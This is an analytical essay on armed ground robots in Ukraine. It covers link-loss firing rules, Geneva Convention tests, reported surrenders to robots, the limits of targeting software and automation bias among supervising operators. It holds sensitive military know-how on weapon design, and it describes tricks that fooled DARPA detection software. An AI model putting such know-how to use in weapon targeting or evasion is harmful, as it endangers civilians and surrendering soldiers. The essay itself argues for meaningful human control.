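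A robot that has stopped can also keep watching. This leaves every decision to people, but it helps only if the information reaches the crew. A weak backup radio might be enough, since a link of 50 kilobits per second, though far too slow for video, can send a 50-kilobyte photograph in eight seconds. The photograph would warn soldiers that somebody was coming. It would be a poor basis for approving a shot, because a man can drop his rifle and raise his hands in less than eight seconds.

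If a gun holds fire when the link fails, the decision to shoot stays with a person, but the gun can't be used while the link is jammed. This is why some people want autonomous fire under jamming. Even a gun that always waits for its operator can keep firing without one if one command starts a burst, another ends it, and the link fails in between. A safer design lets the gun fire only while it keeps receiving the operator's signal, so that losing the link ends the burst.

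An armed robot that loses its link can keep driving without firing, so a crew should set separate rules for movement and firing. Moving can take the robot out of danger and back to where its operator can regain control, whereas firing does nothing to restore the link. A wrong turn usually means losing the machine, although it can also kill a casualty on board, while a wrong shot may kill someone who was surrendering. Tencore's account of AI KIT covers only movement, so a unit could use it on an armed robot and still leave firing to a person.

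The two rules are hardest to separate on a robot that carries explosives, because driving on takes it to the target. The robot could keep going with the charge disarmed until its operator sends a signal to arm it. The operator would then still decide whether to attack, but if the link never came back, the robot would deliver an unexploded charge to the Russians, who could reuse it. Stopping short of the target or turning back avoids that. The crew may still lose the robot, but it meant to blow it up anyway.

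## Whether a machine can tell who may be attacked

Even with a clear picture and a good link, an operator or software has to judge whether it is lawful to shoot the person on the screen. The same rules apply in either case. Most of them are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Ukraine and Russia.

### Four tests before firing

| Test | Articles | What the shooter must perceive | What the shooter must understand from context |
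|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguish fighters from civilians | 48, 50 and 51 | A person's clothing, equipment and movements | Which side he is on, and whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting at that moment |
| Spare anyone hors de combat | 40 and 41 | Raised hands, a sign, a shout, a wound | Whether he means to surrender, or is too badly hurt to fight |
| Avoid excessive civilian harm | 51(5)(b) and 57(2) | People and buildings within reach of the weapon | Who may be out of sight, and how much the attack would achieve |
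| Take precautions | 57 | Changes in the scene up to the moment of firing | Whether another weapon, a warning or a delay would reduce the harm |

A rifle in the camera image does not prove that the person carrying it is a fighter, because police officers and farmers carry guns too. Civilians who join the fighting lose their protection only while they take a direct part in it, so the same person can be a lawful target at noon and protected an hour later. In case of doubt, Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to treat a person as a civilian. Software would need that doubt expressed as a number, and somebody would have to choose the level of doubt at which it holds fire.

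Article 41 protects people who are hors de combat as long as they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape. It covers anyone who "should be recognized" as hors de combat in the circumstances, but does not specify who must do the recognising. It makes more sense to ask what a reasonable soldier would have recognised than what the weapon could detect. If the weapon set the standard, an army could avoid the rule by using weapons with poor cameras. An attacker does not have to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before attacking, though Article 40 forbids ordering that there be no survivors.

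Of the judgments an attacker must make, weighing civilian harm against military advantage depends least on what a camera can show. Software could estimate the reach of a blast and count the people in view, but not those in a cellar. The military advantage depends on the commander's plan, since destroying a dugout matters much more just before an assault than after he has cancelled it. The commander can do most of this weighing before the robot leaves. Article 57 also requires the attacker to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected, and somebody may have to do this in the last few seconds.

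### Surrenders to ground robots

The surrender of the Russians with the cardboard sign shows how late that moment can come. The 3rd Assault Brigade announced it on 9 July 2025 (Hubina, 2025, *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*), and almost everything known about it comes from the brigade. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that an FPV drone and a robot carrying three anti-tank mines, more than 20 kilograms of explosive, hit the entrance to a dugout in the Kharkiv region. The dugout was still partly standing, so the operators got an order to hit it again. A second robot was already approaching when two survivors put out the sign.

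According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*, the operators saw the sign through a drone and called off an attack they had orders to carry out. To show the two men where to go, an officer flew a Mavic, a small camera drone, down to them, and they followed it to the Ukrainian lines. Infantry took them prisoner and occupied the tree line, where two earlier assaults by neighbouring units had failed.

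The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gives a different version, in which the robot launched a rocket and broadcast a demand to surrender or die, and 17 Russians came out. The brigade's account has only two survivors and does not mention a broadcast, so the column probably has details wrong or includes some from another operation. The broadcast is plausible, since UNITED24 Media reports that some Ukrainian robots carry a two-way speaker through which an operator can tell Russian soldiers how to surrender.

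In January 2026 three Russians surrendered to a Droid TW-7.62, a remotely controlled robot with a machine gun and software that detects targets. Adevărul's *Trei soldați ruși s-au predat în fața unui robot de luptă ucrainean* reports that FPV drones had attacked them first and that one was wounded. Enikos' *Ρώσοι στρατιώτες παραδίδονται σε ουκρανικό ρομπότ*, a Greek report based on the Daily Mail, describes a video in which the men lie in the snow in white uniforms as the robot approaches, then get up, walk towards it with their hands raised, and lie down again. Another drone watched from above. Neither report claims that the robot's software recognised the surrender.

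DevDroid, which made the robot, advertised the capture as involving no risk to Ukrainian soldiers. But its head of research, Oleg Fedoryshyn, told Business Insider that he suspected soldiers were nearby and that units don't give manufacturers the full details, according to Antena 3's *Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre*. He also said a robot suits this job because a soldier who pretends to surrender may set off a grenade when his captors come close, and a grenade set off beside a robot would destroy only equipment.

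The 131st Separate Reconnaissance Battalion had soldiers nearby when it took four or five prisoners that winter. In 24 Kanal's *Кричали так, что было слышно далеко* (2026), a robot platoon commander describes reconnaissance groups searching a settlement for almost a day. One group came under fire, lost a man and withdrew. Bomber drones, FPV drones and a robot with a machine gun then attacked for five to seven minutes until the Russians shouted that they wanted to surrender. A reconnaissance group close by was able to communicate with them. A crew watching silent video might have missed the shouting.

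The largest claim comes from Operation Vivaldi, in which Ukraine says it took more than 250 prisoners. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, could not verify this. The video shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding the prisoners. Some prisoners say they had run out of food and had eaten bark and grass, so hunger may well have contributed more to these surrenders than robots did.

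Some surrenders need little interpretation because the two sides arrange them beforehand. Under a Ukrainian programme called "I Want to Live", a Russian soldier could send a text message, agree a time, wait for a flying drone and follow it with his hands up, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*. Software could probably handle a surrender like this, where the person and place are settled in advance, but the men in the dugout had made no such arrangement.

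### The position that Zelensky announced

On 13 April 2026, President Zelensky announced that unmanned systems alone had taken a Russian position for the first time in the war. *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that he did not give the location or scale. Ivan Stupak, a Ukrainian military analyst, told the newspaper it was probably a small, secondary position. Many reports treated the capture as new.

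The operation Zelensky described was most likely the one at the dugout in July 2025, as Defense One reported at the time. He said it took place "without infantry and without losses on our side" and that the occupiers surrendered. The wording of the brigade's July 2025 post is almost identical. Zelensky's office does not seem to have confirmed the connection.

404 Media instead suggests an assault by Khartiia north of Kharkiv, with about 50 flying drones and an unknown number of ground robots. But Khartiia's soldiers found only corpses when they entered the position, and nobody reported a surrender. 404 Media dates the assault to December 2025, which is probably a mistake, because the Kyiv Independent had already reported a Khartiia robot mission in the region in December 2024.

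The other known operations fit the April announcement less well. The reports of the January surrender don't mention a captured position, and a Ukrainian died in the reconnaissance battalion's operation. In February 2026 Khartiia's Lava regiment used only drones and robots to clear a building in Kupiansk, but Gwara Media's *No soldiers were on battlefield* reports ten Russians killed and no prisoners. The April announcement therefore shouldn't count as another surrender to robots.

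### Civilians and casualties

Operators have sometimes helped civilians who remain in the kill zone. In April 2026 a drone crew of the 60th Mechanized Brigade saw a 77-year-old woman struggling along a cratered road near Lyman with two walking sticks. One soldier thought she was short of breath, according to Dnes.bg's *Робот влезе във фронтовата зона*, which relays a report from The Telegraph. The crew covered a robot with a blanket so it wouldn't frighten her, attached a note that read "Grandma, get on!" and sent it to her. The rescue took four hours. Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026) reports that drones also escorted three other civilians from the area to a pickup point.

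The K-2 brigade has evacuated civilians by robot at least twice. A woman in Mykolaivka asked its soldiers for help because constant attacks kept her from leaving, and several drone crews watched the route while the robot carried her out, according to Censor.NET's *Soldiers used ground robot to evacuate resident of Mykolaivka from under shelling*. The brigade also fetched people whom a Russian FPV drone had wounded in their house. *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that soldiers walked the whole way with the robot.

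Units film and publish rescues of civilians, but documented cases in which the operator of an armed ground robot recognised a civilian and held fire are much harder to find. Such cases may still be common, because crews have little reason to publish a video in which nothing happens. The rescues show that operators can recognise a civilian in trouble, but how often they fail to is unknown.

Some civilians are hard to classify even with a clear picture. In October 2026 a local resident cleared obstacles from the path of a National Guard robot on a combat mission, according to NV's *Ukrainian civilian risks life to clear path for frontline ground robotic drone* (2026). Lawyers could disagree about whether he was taking a direct part in the fighting. Software in a Russian drone would probably have classified him as a soldier repairing a military vehicle. Once he walked away he was clearly a civilian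 again, but the software could detect this only if it had tracked him and could apply the rule that civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

Robots carrying the wounded cause a similar problem. Euromaidan Press reports that Russian FPV drones and artillery attack these robots. A wounded passenger is hors de combat, but a vehicle has special legal protection only while its army uses it exclusively for medical work. Ukrainian units often use the same type of robot, and sometimes the same robot, to carry both ammunition and casualties. An attacker therefore has to check what the robot is carrying, and a man under a blanket can look like crates under a tarpaulin.

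### What is known about the software

Manufacturers publish the range at which their software can detect a person, but this is a poor guide to how well the software can tell who the person is. The Johnson criteria, an old rule of thumb for military cameras, suggest that recognising the type of object takes about four times as much detail as detecting it, and identifying it more exactly takes over six times as much. If the Droid TW 12.7's daytime camera can detect a person at up to 1,000 metres, recognition would be possible up to about 250 metres and identification up to about 160. The thermal camera's limits would be roughly 160 and 100 metres. The criteria describe people looking at a screen, and software may do better or worse, but a detail such as an empty hand will always become undetectable at a much shorter distance than the whole body.

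Ukrainian and Russian soldiers often mark themselves with coloured tape, but a thermal camera used at night doesn't show colour. It would probably not show ink on a cardboard sign either, because the whole sign is at about the same temperature. Raised hands would still be visible. Thick smoke can hide a person from an ordinary camera, and some military smoke blocks thermal cameras as well. White winter clothing hides a soldier against snow in daylight, but his body heat may still reveal him to a thermal camera unless he wears an insulating cloak.

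People can also deceive software deliberately. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who writes about military technology, describes a test of DARPA detection software in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers trained the software for six days on marines walking about, then challenged eight marines to reach the robot undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The test is several years old and newer software would probably catch some of these tricks, but an enemy who is trying to stay alive will invent others that were not in the training data.

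Soldiers could trick a gun that always spared people with raised hands by raising their own to get close. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to surrender, but some soldiers may do it anyway. Fedoryshyn's point about grenades also applies here, because a robot can wait while the operator gives instructions, and a mistake risks only the machine. It is harder to limit the risk to the machine when the gun is protecting soldiers in a trench.

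Software could in principle recognise a surrender. General-purpose AI models can already read handwriting in a photograph and describe what the people in it are doing. This does not establish that a small computer on a robot could do the same reliably, with grainy video and within a few seconds. It would also have to recognise surrenders that look different each time. The Russians in the dugout held up a sign, the ones in the settlement shouted, and the three in the snow began and ended by lying down, which soldiers also do to take aim.

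Public tests could answer many of these questions, but neither the Ukrainian military nor DevDroid appears to have published any. The Decoder's account of the CSIS study covers detection range, infantry and decoys but gives no error rate for people. No public figures exist for how often any robot's software at the front mistakes a civilian for a soldier or a Ukrainian for a Russian, how that rate changes in smoke or at night, or how often the software would recognise a surrendering or wounded man. A manufacturer may have good figures and keep them secret so that the enemy cannot exploit them, but outsiders then have no reason to trust the software with a decision to fire.

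### One fighter in a hundred

Where fighters are rare, even software with a low error rate can be wrong about many of the people it flags. Suppose 10,000 people pass a camera and 100 of them are fighters. The software correctly flags 95 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. These figures are invented, but the error rates would be respectable for a detector working from poor video. The software flags 95 fighters and 99 of the 9,900 other people, so about half of those it flags are not fighters.

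The result depends heavily on who is there:

| Share of fighters | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of those flagged who are not fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 9 in 10 | 8,550 | 10 | 0.1% |

To bring the share down to 5 percent in the first case, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one civilian in 2,000. So the same program could be dangerous in a town and accurate in an almost deserted tree line, and a single score from a manufacturer's test would not show the difference.

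The example also assumes that the software classifies each person once. On a guard camera, it does so many times a second, and a villager who walks past every day gives it many more chances to be wrong. Requiring the software to flag somebody several times in a row would reduce random errors, but it would do little to protect a woman whose walking stick looks like a rifle from every angle.

### Soldiers make mistakes too

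Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that frightened soldiers also shoot the wrong people, which is the basis of Arkin's humanitarian argument. The reply is fair, and software should not have to be perfect. A person at the controls can't see into a dugout any better than software can, and the operators in July 2025 came close to killing two men who wanted to surrender. If the Russians had taken a little longer to find some cardboard, the second robot would probably have exploded, and nobody would have done anything unlawful.

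But the operators did stop, which software that could only detect people would not have done. Comparing software only with an operator's worst moments would also be wrong, because an operator who is unsure can ask a drone crew for another angle or talk to the men through a speaker.

The other reply is that an army can restrict autonomous fire to places without civilians. The last row of the table supports this, but it is hard to guarantee that a place has none. The woman near Lyman had walked for hours through the grey zone between the two armies, past the bodies of neighbours who had tried to leave, before the robot reached her.

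Surrender and wounds are a bigger problem for this reply because they occur wherever there are soldiers. Suppose a camera films 100 Russian soldiers and no civilians, and ten of the soldiers are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Software that detects 95 percent of soldiers will flag about 95 of them, including nine or ten whom it is unlawful to attack. A perfect soldier detector would flag all ten. The software wrongly flags these men at the same rate as it correctly flags the others, not at 1 percent, because they have the same bodies and wear the same uniforms.

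The proportion can also change within minutes. A successful attack leaves more people wounded or ready to surrender, so the software is most likely to be wrong right after the most effective attacks. At the dugout, both survivors were surrendering.

An army could program its software not to fire at anyone who is lying still. This would protect some of the wounded, but it would also protect a sniper who is lying still. A rule to fire at anyone who gets up and walks towards the gun, however, would have killed the three Russians in the snow.

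## Whether a person who supervises still judges

Nobody has shown that software at the front can recognise a surrender, so most people who would let it find and track targets also want a person watching who can stop it. This safeguard works only if that person judges for himself. He may not do so because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. He may also have only ten seconds to decide, or a dozen other robots to supervise.

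### The sceptics' case from air defence

Air-defence crews have supervised automatic weapons for decades, and Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that the results are bad. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and looked closely at four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. As designers automated more of the work, operators went from controlling the weapon to passively supervising it. An operator now has little to do until the critical moment, when he has seconds to check a result the software has already produced. Bode and Watts conclude that human control has become meaningless in some situations, and that armies came to accept this gradually, without openly deciding to.

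One case is Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which an Iranian Tor-M1 missile system shot down in January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had attacked bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and commanders had repeatedly warned air-defence crews to expect cruise missiles. The Tor had incomplete data on the traffic in Iranian airspace. According to Iranian commanders, the operator tried to get permission to fire but couldn't get through, and he had about ten seconds to interpret his radar.

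This was a failure of human control, but the operator probably made the mistake himself, with too little time and information, rather than approving a machine's mistake. Bode and Watts think the crew had the system in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused the two.

The American Patriot system provides better evidence that operators defer to the machine. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, the aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, and the crew fired. A paper from CNAS, a Washington think tank, attributes both incidents to a mix of human and machine failures.

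Crews can also make mistakes by ignoring the machine. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. A crew that approved whatever the software proposed would not have killed the people on board.

Bode and Watts chose systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft, so their study can't show how often supervision fails. Other crews may have stopped many bad shots that nobody recorded. Air defence is also unusually rushed. Its closest equivalent on the ground is a turret that shoots at FPV drones, where the operator has about 11 seconds. An operator usually has longer against infantry on foot, unless his army gives him too many guns to watch or presses him to fire faster.

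### Advice from a machine that is guessing

Experiments can test deference more directly, because the researchers control when the machine is wrong. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a series of eight pictures, each for 0.65 seconds and each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a simulated missile. Each participant did this 12 times. The robot had warned participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but they did not know that its opinions were random.

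When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58.3 percent of the time and reversed their decision on whether to kill 61.9 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent, not much better than chance. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In a second experiment, with virtual robots that varied in how human they looked, people again deferred to the robot in most cases.

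People still used some judgement when they reversed their answers. The published figures imply that they abandoned about 72 percent of their wrong answers and about 53 percent of their right ones. If they had reversed answers without regard to whether they had been right, accuracy would have dropped to about 46 percent. Even so, they would have done much better to ignore the robot.

The task made the robot's opinion hard to resist because participants could not look at the symbol again and had nothing else to check the opinion against. Holbrook and colleagues wanted people to feel uncertain and take the stakes seriously, and did not try to reproduce military target identification.

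Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave people more information to base their judgments on. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer, which they did in 23 percent of the cases with advice.

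People with a moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to change their minds on its advice, with a probability of 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those who knew least and 16 percent for those who knew most. A short course might therefore leave an operator more trusting than no course at all. This conclusion is tentative because the differences are small, some of the advice was right, and general knowledge of AI is different from knowing how a particular gun's software fails.

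The best recent evidence on future officers comes from Kahn and colleagues, who repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. These seem to be percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI.

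Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure is a doubtful measure of distrust. The number of trials is about what one would expect if they counted all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45 percent probably includes people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

The comparison doesn't prove that military training reduces automation bias. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the public had answered the survey three years earlier. Cadets may also differ from other students in ways unrelated to training.

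Results differed much more between the two tasks than between the two groups of people. Holbrook's participants gave up about half of their right answers, while even the public in the aircraft experiment followed wrong advice less than a fifth of the time. The most likely reason is that people could check an aircraft's shape against a guide, but had only a fading memory of the symbol. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the use of a talkative humanoid in one, so this explanation is only plausible.

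Both experiments may understate the problem at the front, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's. An operator whose software draws a box round a figure in a tree line sees the machine's answer before he forms his own, and to disagree he has to persuade himself that it is wrong.

The aircraft experiment also measured only what people did with wrong advice, so it could not measure how often they fail to act because the machine has raised no alert. Such failures could matter just as much on a ground robot, since an operator who waits for alerts will miss a camouflaged soldier whenever the software does. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software would make fewer mistakes, but its operator might catch a smaller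 share of them.

People often think they are more resistant to a robot's advice than they are. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot advice on military moral dilemmas, participants questioned whether a robot could understand right and wrong. None mentioned following its advice blindly, and those who agreed with it gave reasons of their own, such as fewer deaths. These answers don't rule out influence, because someone the robot had persuaded could honestly give the same reasons.

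### How many robots one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can manage at once. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah, proposed a simple way to estimate it:

fan-out = time one robot is occupied ÷ part of that time in which it needs the operator

On the Lava regiment's 20-kilometre route, a person drove the robot for 1.4 kilometres. If the robot moved at the same speed throughout, the fan-out is at most 20 ÷ 1.4, or about 14 robots per person. The real number is far lower.

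An operator could handle 14 robots only if each one needed help just as he finished with the last. In practice their needs overlap. The table assumes that each robot needs the operator 7 percent of the time, independently of the others. It also assumes that he checks for drones by looking at each robot's surroundings in turn for five seconds, and that an FPV drone flies at 100 km/h.

| Robots per operator | Chance that a robot needing help finds another already needing it | Distance an FPV drone flies between two looks at the same robot |
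|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 140 m |
| 3 | 14% | 280 m |
| 5 | 25% | 560 m |
| 8 | 40% | 970 m |
| 14 | 61% | 1,800 m |

A robot waiting for the operator stands still in the kill zone. The true chances are also worse than those in the table, because robots already waiting lengthen the queue, and robots in the same sector tend to need help at the same time, since one rainstorm or jammer can stop them all.

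The operator also needs time to work out where a robot is and what is around it before he can drive it. Driving Lava's 1.4 kilometres at 8 km/h takes him 10.5 minutes of a two-and-a-half-hour trip. If he drove that distance in seven 200-metre stretches and needed a minute to orient himself before each, his time would rise to 17.5 minutes, the trip would take 157 minutes, and the fan-out would fall to nine. With 27 interventions, roughly the rate in Viswanath and colleagues' research trials, the fan-out would fall below five even if he drove no further in total. Lava has not said how many interventions its 1.4 kilometres involved.

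US Army experiments support the same conclusion. Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes of the Army Research Laboratory had volunteers look for targets while supervising four or eight simulated ground robots. The volunteers did worse at finding targets when they supervised eight. A software assistant that planned the robots' routes shortened the missions but did not make the volunteers better at spotting targets.

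Two or three supply robots per dispatcher therefore seems a reasonable aim for now, preferably with someone else watching the sky. That would still be a real gain for a brigade that uses one driver per robot.

Fan-out is a poor guide for armed robots because it measures whether an operator can keep up, which he can do by approving every alert at a glance. If an assault triggers alerts from four guns at once and each picture needs 20 seconds of attention, the last picture waits a minute. The limit on robots per operator should depend on how many people he can properly identify during an attack.

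### Ten times faster in Kenya

Armies can also deliberately reduce the time an operator has to decide. In November 2026 the German company ARX Robotics announced that two of its Gereon robots had worked with ASGARD, the British Army's digital targeting network, during the exercise Haraka Storm in Kenya. The robots detected targets and sent the information directly to the network, and an infantry battalion used a Gereon as a remote sentry over a supply route. ARX claims this made the cycle of detecting a target, deciding and responding ten times faster, according to LB.ua's *ARX Robotics першою інтегрувала НРК у мережу виявлення цілей Asgard Британської армії* (2026).

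The claim has spread, and Szondy (2026) put it in a headline, *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster*. But Chip.pl's *Robot znalazł cel, a AI przekazała go dalej. Wojskowi przyspieszyli atak 10-krotnie* (2026) points out that ARX did not publish its method, the times before and after, or an account of what the AI did. So nobody outside the exercise can tell how long a person had to decide.

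The shorter cycle limits how much time a person has to decide. A cycle that used to take an hour would now take six minutes. If most of that hour was spent relaying coordinates by radio, the person deciding may have lost no time. If half of it was spent checking the target, he now has at most a fifth of the time he had before, even if every other step is instantaneous.

An earlier trial in Kenya gives a better idea of where the decision was made. According to Calibre Defence's *Haraka Storm*, a Gereon found an imitation armoured vehicle and sent its coordinates to the exercise headquarters, which attacked it with an HX-2, a Helsing attack drone. The robot's report therefore went through people at a headquarters before the strike. *UGVs put to the test*, in the British Army magazine Soldier, credits the experiment with showing how such systems shorten decision cycles. An officer with only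 coordinates can check whether friendly troops are nearby, but needs a picture to see whether the crew has climbed out with its hands up, which a trial against a dummy vehicle does not test.

The British Army wants to find and strike targets faster. Its head, General Sir Roly Walker, said that its ASGARD targeting system does in minutes what used to take hours, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*. He later said that the planning cycle for a corps, a formation of tens of thousands of soldiers, had fallen from 72 hours to one, and that he did not know what the staff would do with the 71 hours saved. They could spend some of that time checking targets, but Walker also said that ASGARD would let a corps strike up to ten times as many targets in a day, Digi24's *Un moment «tanc versus cal» al secolului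 nostru* reports. If the number of strikes an officer had to approve in a 12-hour shift rose from 12 to 120, the time available for each would fall from an hour to six minutes.

Some of the software Britain is buying is meant for the decision itself. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies to work on ASGARD under an agreement that concentrates on the "Decide" part of finding and striking targets, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Critics told the magazine that faster targeting will inevitably kill more civilians. More deaths are not inevitable, since sending a message faster harms nobody, but the critics are right to worry about human checks. The ministry promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which could mean an hour of an officer's attention or a few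 seconds.

War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, published in October 2026, argues that Western armies cannot keep their present standard of oversight while targeting at machine speed, and that governments should agree now on which judgements should stay with people. The argument seems right for a headquarters with ten times as many targets and the same staff. It is less obviously right for a sentry robot on a supply route, which can often watch a suspicious figure for five minutes without losing anything.

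### What real supervision requires

Bode and Watts think an operator needs to understand how the weapon chooses targets, where it tends to go wrong, and what is happening around it. They think the operator also needs to be able to question its choice. The University of Hertfordshire's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems in 2050*, a short version of their argument, adds that the operator needs enough time to think.

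People need time to judge, but they don't always use it well. Holbrook's participants could look at the picture for as long as they liked, yet still changed their minds in response to a robot's random advice. No experiment has established how many seconds a soldier needs, and the answer surely depends on the picture. The Tor operator had ten seconds, which was too few. A ground robot's crew can often get more time by holding fire.

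A supervisor cannot judge whether to fire when the target is an FPV drone. An article in War on the Rocks argues that keeping a person in the loop sometimes works worse than leaving them out, and gives ships' self-defence systems as an example. Asking someone to approve each shot of an anti-drone turret in the last few seconds would mostly make that person the one to blame.

The evidence for independent information is better. It most likely explains why people resisted wrong advice in the aircraft experiment but gave way in Holbrook's. It also fits the accidents. The crew of the Buk missile launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014 probably had no access to the civilian air traffic data that could have corrected their mistake. By contrast, the operators who spared the two Russians with the cardboard sign saw the sign through a separate drone, not through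 the robot they were about to detonate.

A crew that wants real supervision should therefore give the operator the whole picture, not a cropped one as in the Fort Knox test, and if possible a second camera angle. Crews could also try delaying the software's label for a second or two so that the operator forms an opinion first, though that may be too long in an assault.

An operator needs the authority to refuse an order to strike, and needs to know he has it. The crew at the dugout had orders to strike again and called the attack off. Iran's account of flight 752 describes almost the reverse, an operator who sought permission to fire, could not get it and fired anyway. A better rule is that an operator who gets no answer from his superiors holds fire, at least against people. But such a rule can stop a weapon from being used in time. After the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot crews had to get specific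 authorisation before each engagement. One specialist quoted by Bode and Watts said this took the system "out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for anyone to ask.

Organisations can weaken this authority without abolishing it. Horowitz and Kahn blame the Patriot accidents partly on an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues add that if an organisation's procedures require soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, the organisation is at fault, not the operator. In Ukraine, where units earn points for completed missions, commanders should make sure that a crew loses nothing by calling one off.

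The evidence on training is encouraging but thin. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, and they were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. That is sensible if the description is true. Operators of armed robots have no published error rates for the software, so their units need to show them its failures, such as mistaking a branch for a man or missing a man who is lying still. A unit could also plant false alerts during exercises and count how many the operator rejects. An operator who approves the planted alerts as well as the real ones is not supervising the software, whereas approving every real alert may only mean that the software is good.

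Whether a supervisor can still judge at the front depends on workload. The 3rd Assault Brigade staff member with more than 25 video feeds helps her commander send and redirect robots, and a glance at each feed may be enough for that. A person who approves shots needs to look properly, so he should not drive another robot at the same time, and he should hand over before he tires. This requires more soldiers, so automation saves fewer than it was supposed to. An army that won't assign them should not count on the person at the screen to notice when the machine is wrong.
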